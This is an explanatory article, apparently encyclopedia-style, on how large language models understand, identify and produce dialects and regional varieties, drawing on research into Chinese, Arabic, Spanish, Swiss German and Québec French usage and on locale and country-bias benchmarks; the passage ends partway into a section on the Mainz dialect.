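# Dialects and regional varieties in large language models

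## Dialects, standard varieties and how a language model is trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text in very large collections. Most widely spoken languages exist in many forms. People in Casablanca and Damascus speak Arabic differently, and Chinese speakers in Singapore use words that a reader in Beijing may not know. Models handle some of these forms better than others, and a model that writes faultless standard Chinese can still get an ordinary remark about coffee wrong when it is in a regional variety.

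The coffee example comes from *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions. Native speakers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia wrote the questions about usage in their own region. In one question, somebody recommends *kopi po* to a person who has never tried *kopi*, the local coffee. *Kopi po* is weak coffee, so a sensible reply agrees that a beginner should start with a milder taste. Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly identified *kopi* as a Malay loanword and placed the sentence in Singapore. But it then described *kopi po* as strong black coffee, rejected the sensible reply for contradicting this, and chose one about iced coffee. Overall, the model answered 69.2 per cent of the mainland questions correctly and 36.5 per cent of the Singaporean ones.

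### Variety, standard and dialect

Linguists use the word *variety* for any recognisable form of a language. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, define it as a population of spoken or written texts that share an outside circumstance: who produced them, in what situation, or when. Present-day Canadian French conversation and twentieth-century Scottish novels by women are both varieties. Variation that comes from the situation is called *register*. A lawyer's contract and her text message to her sister differ in register.

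A *standard variety* is the form that schools teach and officials use in writing, such as Standard German. A *dialect* is a non-standard variety tied to a region or a social group. Many linguists use "dialect" more broadly and count the standard as one too, since it also belongs to particular people. *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) describes how all these forms arise in the same way, as people who talk to each other a lot adjust to each other. A couple develops private expressions, a region develops a dialect, and a whole state may converge on one norm.

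A dialect can be defined by social group or ethnicity as well as by region. African American English (also called African American Vernacular English) belongs to a social and ethnic group, and its speakers live all over the United States. In its grammar, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. In *DIALECTBENCH*, Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) gathered existing test data for 281 varieties. Some of the datasets divided a language by country or city, and others by ethnicity or writing system.

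Accent is narrower than dialect because it concerns only pronunciation. A Glaswegian can speak standard English with a strong Glasgow accent, and none of it will show in her emails. Dialect words and grammar do appear in writing, so they are present in the text that a language model processes.

### Where one language ends and another begins

Dialects seldom have sharp geographic boundaries. Across North Africa and the Middle East, people generally understand their neighbours, but small differences add up over distance, and speakers from the far ends may not understand each other at all. Such a chain of dialects is called a *dialect continuum*, and it makes mutual understanding an unreliable test of whether two people speak the same language. Understanding may also go only one way. In *Nailing Jello to the Wall*, an essay from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, the writer recalls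 fellow English speakers in the United States who seemed to understand him perfectly well although he could not understand them.

Speech also varies gradually between dialect and standard within one place. In southern Germany, according to *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), speakers move along a range between the base dialect and the written standard, with no clear boundary between the two.

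Politics often decides whether a variety counts as a language or a dialect when linguistics cannot. People disagree about whether Scots is a dialect of English or a separate language, and whether Chinese is one language with many dialects or a family of languages. Grieve and colleagues recommend the term "variety" partly because it lets linguists avoid such disputes. A variety's label can also change, as it did for Luxembourgish. Linguists long treated it as a variety of German, and it descends from Moselle Franconian, a dialect group also spoken across the border in Germany. Luxembourg gave it legal status in 1984, and it is now the national language.

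Software still needs labels for languages, and it usually takes them from the lists of codes published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under ISO's *Codes for the representation of names of languages* (2007), two varieties normally count as one language if each group of speakers understands the other without having to learn the other variety. But varieties whose speakers barely understand each other can also count as one language if they share a literature or ethnic identity, and varieties whose speakers communicate well enough can count as separate languages if their speakers have separate identities. Arabic has one code in the older two-letter list and had more than thirty in the detailed list of 2007, so a developer who reports that a model "supports Arabic" may mean one language or dozens.

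### Several standards, and two varieties side by side

Some languages have more than one standard. Spain, Mexico and Argentina each have their own educated usage, as do Portugal and Brazil, and Britain and the United States. A Mexican newspaper is written in standard Mexican Spanish, not in a dialect of the Spanish of Madrid. Regional usage can also be formal. *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test in which a model must pick the more Québécois of two sentences, includes a warning in its prompt that Québec French can be formal, technical or institutional as well as colloquial. Software often handles national differences with a *locale*, a language paired with a country, which is a crude guide to how any particular person writes.

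Arabic speakers, by contrast, share a formal variety, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which they use alongside the spoken dialects. The linguist Charles Ferguson's *Diglossia* (1959) gave this arrangement its English name. It described communities that use a "high" variety for sermons, news broadcasts and most writing, and a "low" variety with family, with friends and while shopping. His cases were Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. Children pick up the low variety at home and learn the high one at school. A person who speaks the high variety while shopping sounds ridiculous, and so does an outsider who gives a formal speech in the low one.

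In *diglossia*, nobody uses the high variety for everyday conversation, whereas plenty of people in Tehran speak something close to standard Persian at home. Ferguson also noticed that Arabic speakers would say that a fluent dialect speaker "doesn't know Arabic", meaning the high variety. This attitude matters for language technology. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, who organised a contest for models of dialectal Arabic, point out in the opening paper of the Association for Computational Linguistics' *VarDial 2026* (2026) that MSA has no native speakers and that many Arabs are not proficient in it. Those who are proficient tend to be better educated and better off, so a chatbot that works well only in MSA serves people who are already advantaged.

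### What differs between varieties

Vocabulary is the most visible difference. For "see", written Arabic has *ra'ā* and Egyptian conversation has *šāf*, and Ferguson reported that when newspapers quoted a remark containing *šāf*, they printed *ra'ā* instead. Whole phrases vary too. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, give the example of a person who talks too much: Americans say he could talk someone's head off, the British that he could talk the hind legs off a donkey, and Australians that he could talk underwater with a mouth full of marbles. (The *dialect gap* of their title is the loss in a model's performance when a dialect replaces the standard variety.)

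Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings are easier to misread, because their written form doesn't show the difference. In Singapore and Malaysia 做工 (*zuògōng*) commonly means having a job, while on the Chinese mainland it more often means the workmanship of an object.

Grammar can differ a great deal. Classical Arabic marks three noun cases with endings, while the spoken dialects mark none. Spelling varies most where schools do not enforce a standard. Luxembourgish has an official orthography, last updated in 2019, but schools do not teach it systematically, so people spell the same word in many ways. Script varies independently of grammar and spelling. Writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional Chinese characters, while those in mainland China and Singapore use simplified ones.

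Politeness also depends on the variety. In most of Spain, a speaker says *vosotros* to a group of friends and *ustedes* to a group of strangers. Latin Americans say *ustedes* to both, so *ustedes* can sound distant in Madrid and warm in Lima.

### How a model is made

A developer starts by collecting text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then filters out duplicates and junk. These steps largely fix the mix of varieties in the training data.

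Next, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list that often has 100,000 entries or more. Developers usually build the list by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list is full. As a result, a common word becomes a single token, while a rare word or an unusual spelling of a common one is split into several.

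In *pretraining*, the model goes through the text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower a penalty. For each token, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Because the procedure minimises the average penalty over the whole collection, common patterns count for more than rare ones. Grieve and colleagues conclude that every language model is a model of whichever variety its training text represents, even if nobody has identified that variety.

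Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. Developers turn it into an assistant by *fine-tuning* it on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, such as questions with good answers. In *preference training*, people or a scoring model rate alternative answers, and further training pushes the model towards the higher-rated ones. These stages affect how a model responds more than what it knows. Beauchemin and colleagues tested 21 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to follow requests, on the meaning of Québec expressions. The tuned versions scored only 2.3 points higher on average. The models just had to give the number of the right definition, so better instruction-following could do little to raise their scores. Each stage can widen the gap between the standard variety and the dialects, but developers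 can also repeat each one on regional text to narrow it.

### Four abilities

"Handling a dialect" covers at least four abilities, which researchers test in different ways.

Beauchemin and colleagues test whether a model understands dialect input by showing it an expression with ten possible definitions. One item is *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", which in Québec means "brace yourself".

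A model may also *carry out a task* posed in dialect, such as solving a maths problem worded in African American English. The dialect changes only the wording, and the comparison is with the same problem in standard English. A model can reach the right answer despite misreading a word, and it can do worse on the dialect version even when it understands every word.

*Identifying* a variety means naming the variety or varieties a text could belong to. Qwen3-30B did this when it correctly named Singapore in the coffee question, although it then got the drink wrong.

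Finally, a model may *produce* a variety because the user asks for it or writes in it. Robinson and colleagues' contest tested this for the Arabic of Morocco, Egypt, Palestine, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Earlier work had found that many models understand dialectal Arabic better than they write it, because they strongly tend to reply in Modern Standard Arabic. In the contest, human judges found that some systems had picked up dialect words and phrases but had become less fluent or coherent.

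Using a dialect well also requires knowing when an expression is appropriate, which a test of definitions cannot measure. Beauchemin and colleagues note that a model could match the Québec expression *lâcher son fou* (to let loose and have fun) to the right definition every time and still use it somewhere inappropriate, such as a business meeting.

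## Why nationality does not settle language

To use the right variety, a chatbot needs some evidence of which one a person uses. Country is the easiest evidence to collect, because a phone's settings or internet address usually reveals it. But most countries contain several varieties, and many varieties have speakers in more than one country.

### Many varieties in one country, one variety in many

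Switzerland has four national languages: German, French, Italian and Romansh. In 2022, 61.8 per cent of residents counted standard German or a Swiss German dialect among their mother tongues, according to Federal Statistical Office data reported in Jan de Boer's *What are the most commonly spoken languages in Switzerland?* That figure combines the two varieties of Swiss diglossia. At work, 62.6 per cent of people use dialect and 33.6 per cent use standard German, according to de Boer's *English the fourth most common language in the Swiss workplace, data reveals*. Swissinfo's *English and other foreign languages on rise in Switzerland* reports that 24 per cent of residents had a main language other than the national ones in 2023. Citizenship is no better a guide to language than residence, since around a third of the population are not Swiss citizens.

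In the United States, 22 per cent of people aged five and over spoke a language other than English at home between 2017 and 2021, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data on Detailed Languages Spoken at Home* (2025). About 44.9 million people, or one in seven, speak Spanish at home, and more than half of them live in California, Texas or Florida, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak Spanish at home?* A Cuban family in Miami and a Mexican family in Houston use different everyday Spanish words, and an American address doesn't show that either family speaks Spanish at all.

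Varieties also cross borders. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, looked at sentences that translators from many Arab cities had each put into their own dialect. For "Where is the station?", translators from twelve countries, including Tunisia, Sudan, Syria and Oman, wrote exactly the same words. For "What is the flight number?", the Moroccan version matched the Iraqi and Qatari ones, although Morocco is at the opposite end of the Arab world.

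### Country codes and geolocated text

Software tends to treat a country as if it were a language variety. Programs use a locale code, such as *es-MX* for Spanish in Mexico, to choose spellings, date formats and currency signs. The internet standard for these codes, *Language Tags* (Phillips and Davis, 2009), also lets a code specify a script, as in *zh-Hant-TW* for Chinese in traditional characters in Taiwan, or a "variant", as in *sl-nedis* for the Nadiza dialect of Slovenian.

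The programming language Java follows the same scheme. According to *Language Tags*, a programmer's guide, the region must be a country code or a United Nations area code, such as 029 for the Caribbean. Dialects that language, script and region cannot express go into the variant field. But most menus offer only language and country pairs. Choosing *de-CH*, German in Switzerland, normally gets a user the standard German that Swiss people write, not the dialect they speak. Swiss German has a separate code, *gsw*, which it shares with the Alsatian spoken in France.

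Researchers often label dialect text by its author's location, because paying native speakers to label thousands of posts is expensive. The organisers of NADI, a yearly contest in identifying Arabic dialects, have collected tweets by people who had tweeted from one place for ten months and labelled each tweet with that place. An Egyptian living in Kuwait would therefore count as a speaker of Kuwaiti Arabic. A system trained on such labels can also learn to rely on place names instead of dialect. In the contest's 2021 data, 52 of the 66 tweets that mentioned Lebanon were labelled "Lebanon", so a system could often get the label right from the country's name alone.

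Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues (2024), in *NADI 2024*, checked how often the location was right. They took 75 dialectal tweets from each of 14 countries and showed all of them to native speakers, three from each country that took part. The speakers had to decide whether someone who spoke one of their own country's dialects could have written the tweet. A tweet counted as valid if one of the three said yes and another said yes or maybe. Nine countries had complete results:

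| Location of the tweets | Valid in that country's dialects, out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 71 | 95% |
| Sudan | 64 | 85% |
| Syria | 64 | 85% |
| Palestine | 61 | 81% |
| Yemen | 57 | 76% |
| Iraq | 54 | 72% |
| Algeria | 49 | 65% |
| Morocco | 43 | 57% |
| Tunisia | 37 | 49% |
| All nine | 500 of 675 | 74% |

Algerians accepted 39 of the 75 tweets from Tunisia, two more than the Tunisians did. Some of the rejections may reflect gaps in the annotators' knowledge rather than the location, since three people cannot know every dialect of their country. But the test was also lenient, because annotators judged only whether a tweet *could* have come from the country. A tweet with a "correct" label might fit many other countries equally well.

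### How often a text belongs to one country

Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, measured that overlap. They recruited three more annotators each from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, bringing the total to 33 people from 11 countries, and asked them the same question about the same tweets. Of the 978 dialect tweets accepted by speakers from at least one country, only 249, about 25 per cent, were valid in a single country.

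Grouping the countries into regions did not remove the overlap. The researchers used five regions (the Maghreb, the Nile Basin, the Levant, the Gulf and the Gulf of Aden) and counted a tweet as valid in a region if speakers from at least one of its countries had accepted it. Of the tweets, 56 per cent were valid in more than one region, and about 12 per cent were valid in all five. Yemen, the only country representing the Gulf of Aden, had just 11 tweets that were not valid in any other region. The true overlap is probably larger, because annotators from the remaining Arab countries could only add to the places where a tweet is valid.

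This result shows that a piece of writing often reveals very little about its author's country, not that the dialects are nearly the same. A Moroccan and an Iraqi may both accept a tweet because it contains none of the words on which they differ. The annotators were also mostly young and highly educated, and the data left out Arabic in Latin letters, which is common in the Maghreb.

Keleg and colleagues found that many tweets of about 16 to 25 words were valid in several countries, although researchers had usually assumed that only very short texts were ambiguous. A tweet's length was only weakly correlated with the number of countries where it was valid (−0.28). Its degree of dialect, which annotators had rated on a scale from 0 for Modern Standard Arabic to 1 for strongly colloquial Arabic, was a better predictor (−0.52).

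Lists of "distinctive" dialect words did not solve the problem either. Sixty of the tweets contained words that one published list gives as Egyptian. Egyptians accepted 36 of these tweets, and only 21 were valid in Egypt alone. One of the listed words, *ḥadd*, means "someone" in Egyptian Arabic but "limit" in the standard language. It appeared in a football tweet about Tunisia's chances "up to now", and Algerians and Tunisians accepted that tweet but Egyptians did not.

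### The ceiling on naming one dialect

Most systems for identifying Arabic dialects have had to choose exactly one label per text. Keleg and Magdy showed that this limits the score of even a perfect system. Suppose that a sentence is valid in both Jordan and Palestine, and that the dataset labels it with whichever country its author was in. A system that knows the sentence fits both must still name one, and it will match the label half the time. For a sentence valid in *n* dialects, the chance of a match is 1/*n*. If *P*ₙ is the share of sentences valid in exactly *n* dialects, the highest accuracy that a system can expect is

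*P*₁ + *P*₂/2 + *P*₃/3 + … = Σ *P*ₙ/*n*.

If 40 per cent of the sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the ceiling is 60 + 40/2 = 80 per cent. With the regional figures for the 978 tweets, the ceiling is 44 + 18/2 + 14/3 + 12/4 + 12/5, or about 63 per cent. The ceiling for countries must be lower. A quarter of the tweets were valid in only one country, and if all the others were valid in just two, the ceiling would be about 63 per cent, but many were valid in far more.

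The formula assumes that the label is equally likely to be any of the valid dialects. If a dataset contains mostly Egyptian tweets, a system can exceed the formula's ceiling by guessing Egypt whenever Egypt is possible. Some published results also seem too high for this ceiling. One system reached 93.6 per cent in telling five city dialects and Modern Standard Arabic apart. However, its test sentences came from translators who had translated the same source text into each variety, and Keleg and colleagues suspect that, to set their versions apart, the translators added more dialect features than ordinary tweets contain.

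An answer that disagrees with a country label can still be correct. Keleg and Magdy trained a classifier to assign texts to one of 18 countries, and it agreed with the label for 50.7 per cent of the test tweets. Native speakers of seven dialects then examined 490 cases in which the classifier had named their country and the label had named another. They accepted the classifier's answer in 325 cases, about 66 per cent. Counting those as correct raised the classifier's average F1 for the seven dialects, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a system names a dialect wrongly and when it misses a valid one, from 0.56 to 0.72. These results don't measure how well today's chatbots recognise a variety, but anyone who scores chatbots against a single country label will count some good answers as mistakes.

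### Letting a text have several labels

*Multi-label identification* replaces the choice of one dialect with a yes-or-no decision for each. A system may mark a sentence as possible in Jordan, Palestine and Syria but not in Egypt. This also suits annotators, because Arabic speakers can usually tell whether a sentence sounds possible in their own dialect but find it hard to list the other countries where it would. Earlier projects added a "general" dialect category, but annotators disagreed about its meaning. Some hardly used it, while others chose it whenever they were unsure. Separate decisions also make a dataset easier to extend, because adding Libya later doesn't change any existing labels.

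The difficulty is getting enough training data. Annotating 1,120 tweets for *NADI 2024* cost about $1,700, and systems need tens of thousands of tweets. The contest therefore gave its entrants older tweets labeled with one country each and tested their systems on new tweets with several labels. Only three teams took part in that task, and the best reached an F1 of 0.51.

A tweet from outside Egypt can still be acceptable Egyptian Arabic, so a developer who trains an Egyptian Arabic classifier with tweets from Egypt as positive examples and all other tweets as negative ones will mislabel some of the data. Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*. They trained one classifier per country and tracked how often it predicted each example's label during training.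 They then showed an Egyptian 30 tweets labelled "non-Egyptian" for which the Egyptian classifier had predicted that label less than 40 per cent of the time. The Egyptian accepted all 30, but accepted two of ten for which the classifier had always predicted the label. The classifier had kept getting the 30 tweets wrong because they were mislabelled, not because they were hard to classify.

Mekky and colleagues then generated new labels automatically. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each tweet was possible in each of 18 countries. They also built new classifiers whose negative examples came only from strongly dialectal tweets from distant regions. GPT-4o was better at moderately dialectal tweets, and the classifiers were more precise on strongly dialectal ones, so they combined the two according to each tweet's level of dialect. Their final model reached an F1 of 0.69 on the 1,000 test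 tweets, against 0.55 for the best earlier system.

Most of the gain came from better labels, although the title credits *curriculum learning*, which means introducing the training examples in order of difficulty. The model already reached 0.68 without a curriculum, and one of the two curricula lowered the score. Researchers have begun similar work on other languages, including English. *DialectLLM* (2026) turns dialogues in standard American English into other dialects and adds a second label whenever every change it made is also valid in a second dialect, which is most likely in short conversations.

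### Guessing a country from a language

The opposite mistake is to infer a country from the language of a question. People in Madrid and Mexico City would use the same Spanish words to ask for the emergency phone number, but the correct answers differ. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test built at Google to see which country's answer a model gives when the question doesn't name a country. It has 44 questions on topics such as the retirement age, the currency and the shape of a stop sign. Translators put the questions into 12 languages and supplied answers for 49 locales, 2,156 answers in all.

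The researchers use two measures. *Global bias* is about the United States, and they calculate it for the 11 languages other than English. A simple count of American answers would mislead, because other countries sometimes have the same rule: LocQA gives 21 as the legal drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States. So the measure subtracts the share of American answers one would expect by coincidence from the share the model gives:

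*B*(US) = observed share of American answers − expected share.

The expected share is the average proportion of a language's locales whose correct answer is the same as the American one. *Regional bias* compares countries that share a language. For a country *c*, it is

*B*(*c*) = *c*'s share of the model's matching answers ÷ *c*'s share of the matches in the answer key.

A value of 1 is neutral. If a country accounted for 5 per cent of the matches in the key and 3 per cent of those in the model's answers, its value would be 0.6.

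Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models from American, Chinese and other developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, giving them only the question. The American answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses on average, against an expected 26 per cent. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Most of the excess came from the 17.5 per cent of responses that gave the right local answer and added the American one, as when a Korean asking for an international dialling code got the codes of Korea, the United States and Japan. Another 6.5 per cent gave the American answer and left out the local one. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the American constitution.

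In Spanish, models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. They also under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia in English, and Haiti, Congo and Mali in French. Countries with larger populations tended to score higher, but a tenfold increase in speakers added only 0.19 to a country's regional score, and population explained about 41 per cent of the variation.

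Such skews may not all be faults. The measure gives each country equal weight, but a model that can offer only one Spanish answer will be right for more people if it gives Mexico's rather than Honduras's. Hondurans then get the wrong answer every time. The scores also depend on how often a model answers. The automatic judge, another language model, found no usable answer in 18.2 per cent of responses, and models that often declined to answer had lower American bias for that reason. The ranking of models stayed broadly similar when the researchers left those responses out.

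They also compared open models before and after instruction tuning. In every model family, tuning raised the American bias, while it tended to lower the regional bias. Tuned models list more answers, so no single country where the language is spoken dominates as much, but the added answer is very often the American one. The rise in the number of answers correlated strongly with the rise in American bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was much weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

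Models similarly tend to assume a Chinese context when prompted in Chinese. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 short questions about taxes, employment rights and public services in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5 per cent of responses to English and China's rules in 53.3 per cent of responses to Chinese. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed this pattern. Without that instruction, many answers compared countries or stayed general, particularly in English. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance may therefore get an explanation of China's system, which she cannot use.

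### What a system could use instead

A user's own text is the most direct evidence of the variety they use, and using it requires no extra effort from them. However, it works well only when the text is strongly dialectal. A system should therefore consider several possible varieties and treat a message close to the standard as almost no evidence. Diglossia adds to the problem, since many Arabic speakers will write to a chatbot in the standard variety. Inferring people's origin from their writing also reduces their privacy, and Mekky and colleagues warn that the same technology could be used for profiling and surveillance.

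A stated preference is more reliable, because the user knows which variety she wants. But she has to find the setting, and a menu of countries may not include her variety. One permanent choice may not be enough, since a Swiss employee could reasonably want dialect in a chat with friends and standard German in a letter to a client. The language setting also has to be separate from the choice of country whose rules apply, or the Chinese speaker in Germany will have the same problem.

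A clarifying question can settle either matter. However, it adds a turn to the conversation, and Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. They recommend asking when the answer depends on the country and the user has not named one. If the system answers first, it should state at the start which country it has assumed, or briefly cover several. Similarly, a chatbot that is unsure which of two regional meanings someone intends could say which one it has assumed.

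Asking the user helps only if the model then uses the reply. *MAPLE* (2026) tests this by supplying a country with questions such as "Which football league is the top flight?", then changing the country and checking whether the answer changes. Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated LocQA with the locale stated in the prompt. American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in the more accurate models.

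## Do models know regional words and expressions?

A system that has worked out which variety someone uses still has to understand the words. Researchers test this with material native to the variety, such as idioms, slang or entries from a dialect dictionary. Beauchemin and colleagues argue that idioms reveal more than grammar does, because a model trained only on metropolitan French, the French of France, can infer much of Québec grammar but has no basis for inferring the meaning of idioms that grew out of Québec's own history.

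### Chinese in five regions

For RegioZH, the test with the coffee question, Zheng and colleagues recruited three writers from each region, who checked the meanings of local expressions in dictionaries, encyclopaedias and news articles. Three Chinese linguists then reviewed all 2,750 draft questions and kept 2,607. A typical question gives a remark and four replies, and the model must pick the replies that show a correct understanding of the remark, or those that show a misunderstanding. More than one reply may qualify, and the model gets credit only for picking all of those that do and no others. There are 15 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 7 per cent of the time.

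The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Region | People | Average of 11 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 85.6 | 58.1 | 81.0 (GPT-5.1) |
| Taiwan | 83.4 | 60.9 | 81.9 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Hong Kong | 81.5 | 39.4 | 80.8 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Singapore | 79.5 | 31.5 | 57.7 (GPT-5.1) |
| Malaysia | 78.1 | 54.2 | 73.6 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

In four regions the best model came within five points of the human score, but in Singapore the best model fell 22 points short. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost matched people on Hong Kong questions but answered only 42.7 per cent of the Singaporean ones correctly. A regional focus did not help much. SEA-LION-v4-27B, built for Southeast Asian languages, scored 36.9 per cent on Singapore, 74.2 per cent on Taiwan and 8.5 per cent on Hong Kong.

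Weak models pull down the averages in every region. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, scored between 6 and 21 per cent across the five regions. A program that always gave a region's most common set of answers would get 20.5 per cent, so Gemma's scores may reflect trouble with the question format as much as ignorance of regional words.

The number of correct replies per question also varies by region, which affects a score that requires an exact match. Zheng and colleagues recalculated the averages as if every region had the same mix of questions. Singapore rose to 39.7 per cent and Hong Kong fell to 35.2, which put Hong Kong last. The gap between Taiwan and Singapore shrank from 29 points to 19. Models do know some regions' usage much better than others', but part of the published gap comes from how the writers built the questions.

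### Noticing a word without understanding it

A model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge, and a different prompt might bring it out. Zheng and colleagues tried two longer prompts on five of the models. In the first, a *persona* prompt, they told the model to act as an expert in the region's language and culture. This raised the score in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region. The average gain was nearly four points in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore and about one point on the mainland. In the second, they told the model to identify the region, then explain the local terms, and only then choose an answer. This helped in only 14 combinations. GPT-5.1 improved in every region, while Ministral-3-14B, from the French company Mistral, got much worse on the Malaysian and Singaporean questions. If a model gets the local term wrong in an early step, the mistake carries into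 the later ones.

Zheng and colleagues take the gains as a sign that models have some regional knowledge that they do not reliably use. That is plausible, particularly for GPT-5.1, but the effect is small. Shuffling the order of the options changed a model's score by 1.3 points on average, and a four-point gain still leaves most of the Singaporean shortfall.

In Malaysian and Singaporean coffee shops, 踢球 (*tīqiú*), literally "kick a ball", can mean a cup of Milo, a chocolate malt drink. In one question, somebody recalls always enjoying a cup of 踢球 as a child, and one of the replies is that it was naughty to play football in a coffee shop. A model could fail to spot the misunderstanding because it gave the word little weight, or because it gave the word plenty of weight but the wrong meaning.

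Zheng and colleagues examined *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model processes the next one. They left out Hong Kong because its questions are mostly in Cantonese, so almost every word would count as regional. In GLM-4-32B, a Chinese open model, regional words in the Singaporean questions received 0.0051 of the total attention in the final layer, more than those from any other region. Taiwanese words received 0.0038. Yet the model gave the correct set of answers an average probability of 0.075 on the Singaporean questions and 0.341 on the Taiwanese ones.

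They also asked the models to explain the regional words. In 60 per cent of the Singaporean questions that GLM got wrong, it misexplained or skipped at least one regional word. The figure was 67 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 92 per cent for SeaLLMs-v3-7B, another model for Southeast Asian languages. The mainland questions contain about three regional terms each. In half of those that GLM got wrong, it explained every term correctly but failed to combine them into the right reading.

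Attention weights are weak evidence on their own because they show that a word influenced the computation but not what the model took it to mean. The explanations, which three language models graded by majority vote, are more informative. The grades matched those of human annotators in 87 of 100 sampled cases.

GLM also assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers. On Singaporean questions, the probability it gave an answer differed from how often such answers were right by an average of 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the probabilities to make them more even reduced the gap to 0.42 but did not correct any answers. A chatbot that asked about a regional meaning only when GLM's probabilities were low would therefore often fail to ask when it had misunderstood.

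### Québec and metropolitan idioms

Beauchemin and colleagues tested 111 models on 4,633 Québec expressions and 171 single words, such as *tiguidou*, which people say when something has gone extremely well. They also collected 4,938 expressions from metropolitan France for comparison. Each question offered one correct definition, taken from dictionaries and websites, and nine wrong ones, so a model that guesses gets about 10 per cent. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for wrong definitions that were "believable, but wrong", discarded those too close to the real meaning, and checked the rest by hand.

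Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the metropolitan expressions, and 28 showed no significant difference. Ten did better on the Québec ones, but nearly all of these scored below 20 per cent on them, so their advantage means little. Some individual scores, in per cent:

| Model | Québec expressions | Metropolitan expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
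| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (base model) | 57.4 | 84.7 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 53.9 | 81.5 |
| Chocolatine-2-14B | 11.3 | 72.1 |
| Random choice | 9.9 | 10.4 |

The strongest models score only a few points lower on Québec expressions than on metropolitan French ones, but the gap looks larger when measured in mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 got more than four times as many Québec expressions wrong as metropolitan ones, and GPT-5.1 got nearly six times as many wrong.

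Chocolatine-2's developer specialised it in French using English text machine-translated into the standard variety. The model scored 72 per cent on metropolitan idioms but barely better than chance on Québec ones. None of the French-specialised models reached the top group, which is one reason to train on text from Québec. Model size was also a poor predictor of performance, as seven models with 32 billion parameters scored from 4 to 54 per cent on the Québec expressions.

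Models marketed for their reasoning did no better as a group. Beauchemin and colleagues explain that a model cannot work out an idiom's meaning by reasoning if it doesn't already know the idiom. This fits with GPT-5.1's gains from step-by-step prompting on RegioZH, where each question gives the model a conversation and several replies to reason about, far more than an idiom alone provides.

Most of the weak models in Beauchemin and colleagues' tests score around 10 per cent on both Québec and metropolitan expressions, which looks like guessing. The base version of Gemma-2-9B scored 2 per cent on the Québec expressions and under 1 per cent on the metropolitan ones, so it was probably failing to give a usable answer. These figures cast doubt on Beauchemin and colleagues' view that the many scores below chance are a sign that training on metropolitan French actively misleads models.

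The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The metropolitan set came mainly from a book of the French public's 1,001 favourite expressions, while the Québec set came mostly from a general dictionary and a collection of proverbs, so the Québec expressions may be rarer or more dated. Nobody gave either test to people, so it is unclear how many of the 4,633 an ordinary Quebecer would recognise. The strongest models' training data may also have included some of the source websites, and GPT models may be better at identifying wrong definitions that another GPT model wrote.

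Newer models do well when they only have to identify which word is used in Québec. *QFrBLiMa* contains 241 pairs of words with the same meaning, which the Québec government's terminology database assigns to different sides of the Atlantic. A jigsaw, for instance, is a *puzzle* in France and a *casse-tête* in Québec. Each pair appears in five pairs of sentences, and a model has to pick the Québec sentence twice, with the order reversed the second time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly both times for 93.5 per cent of the sentence pairs, while random guessing would give 25 per cent. The words come from an official reference work and name ordinary things, so the test is easier than one on idioms.

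### The dialect of Mainz

*Meenzerisch*, the dialect of the German city of Mainz, is mainly spoken, whereas French and Chinese speakers in all these regions write a great deal. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) turned a printed dictionary from 1966 into a test covering 2,351 dialect words. They scanned the book, corrected the text by hand and had a language model extract the definitions. Six of 100 sampled entries had a seriously wrong definition.

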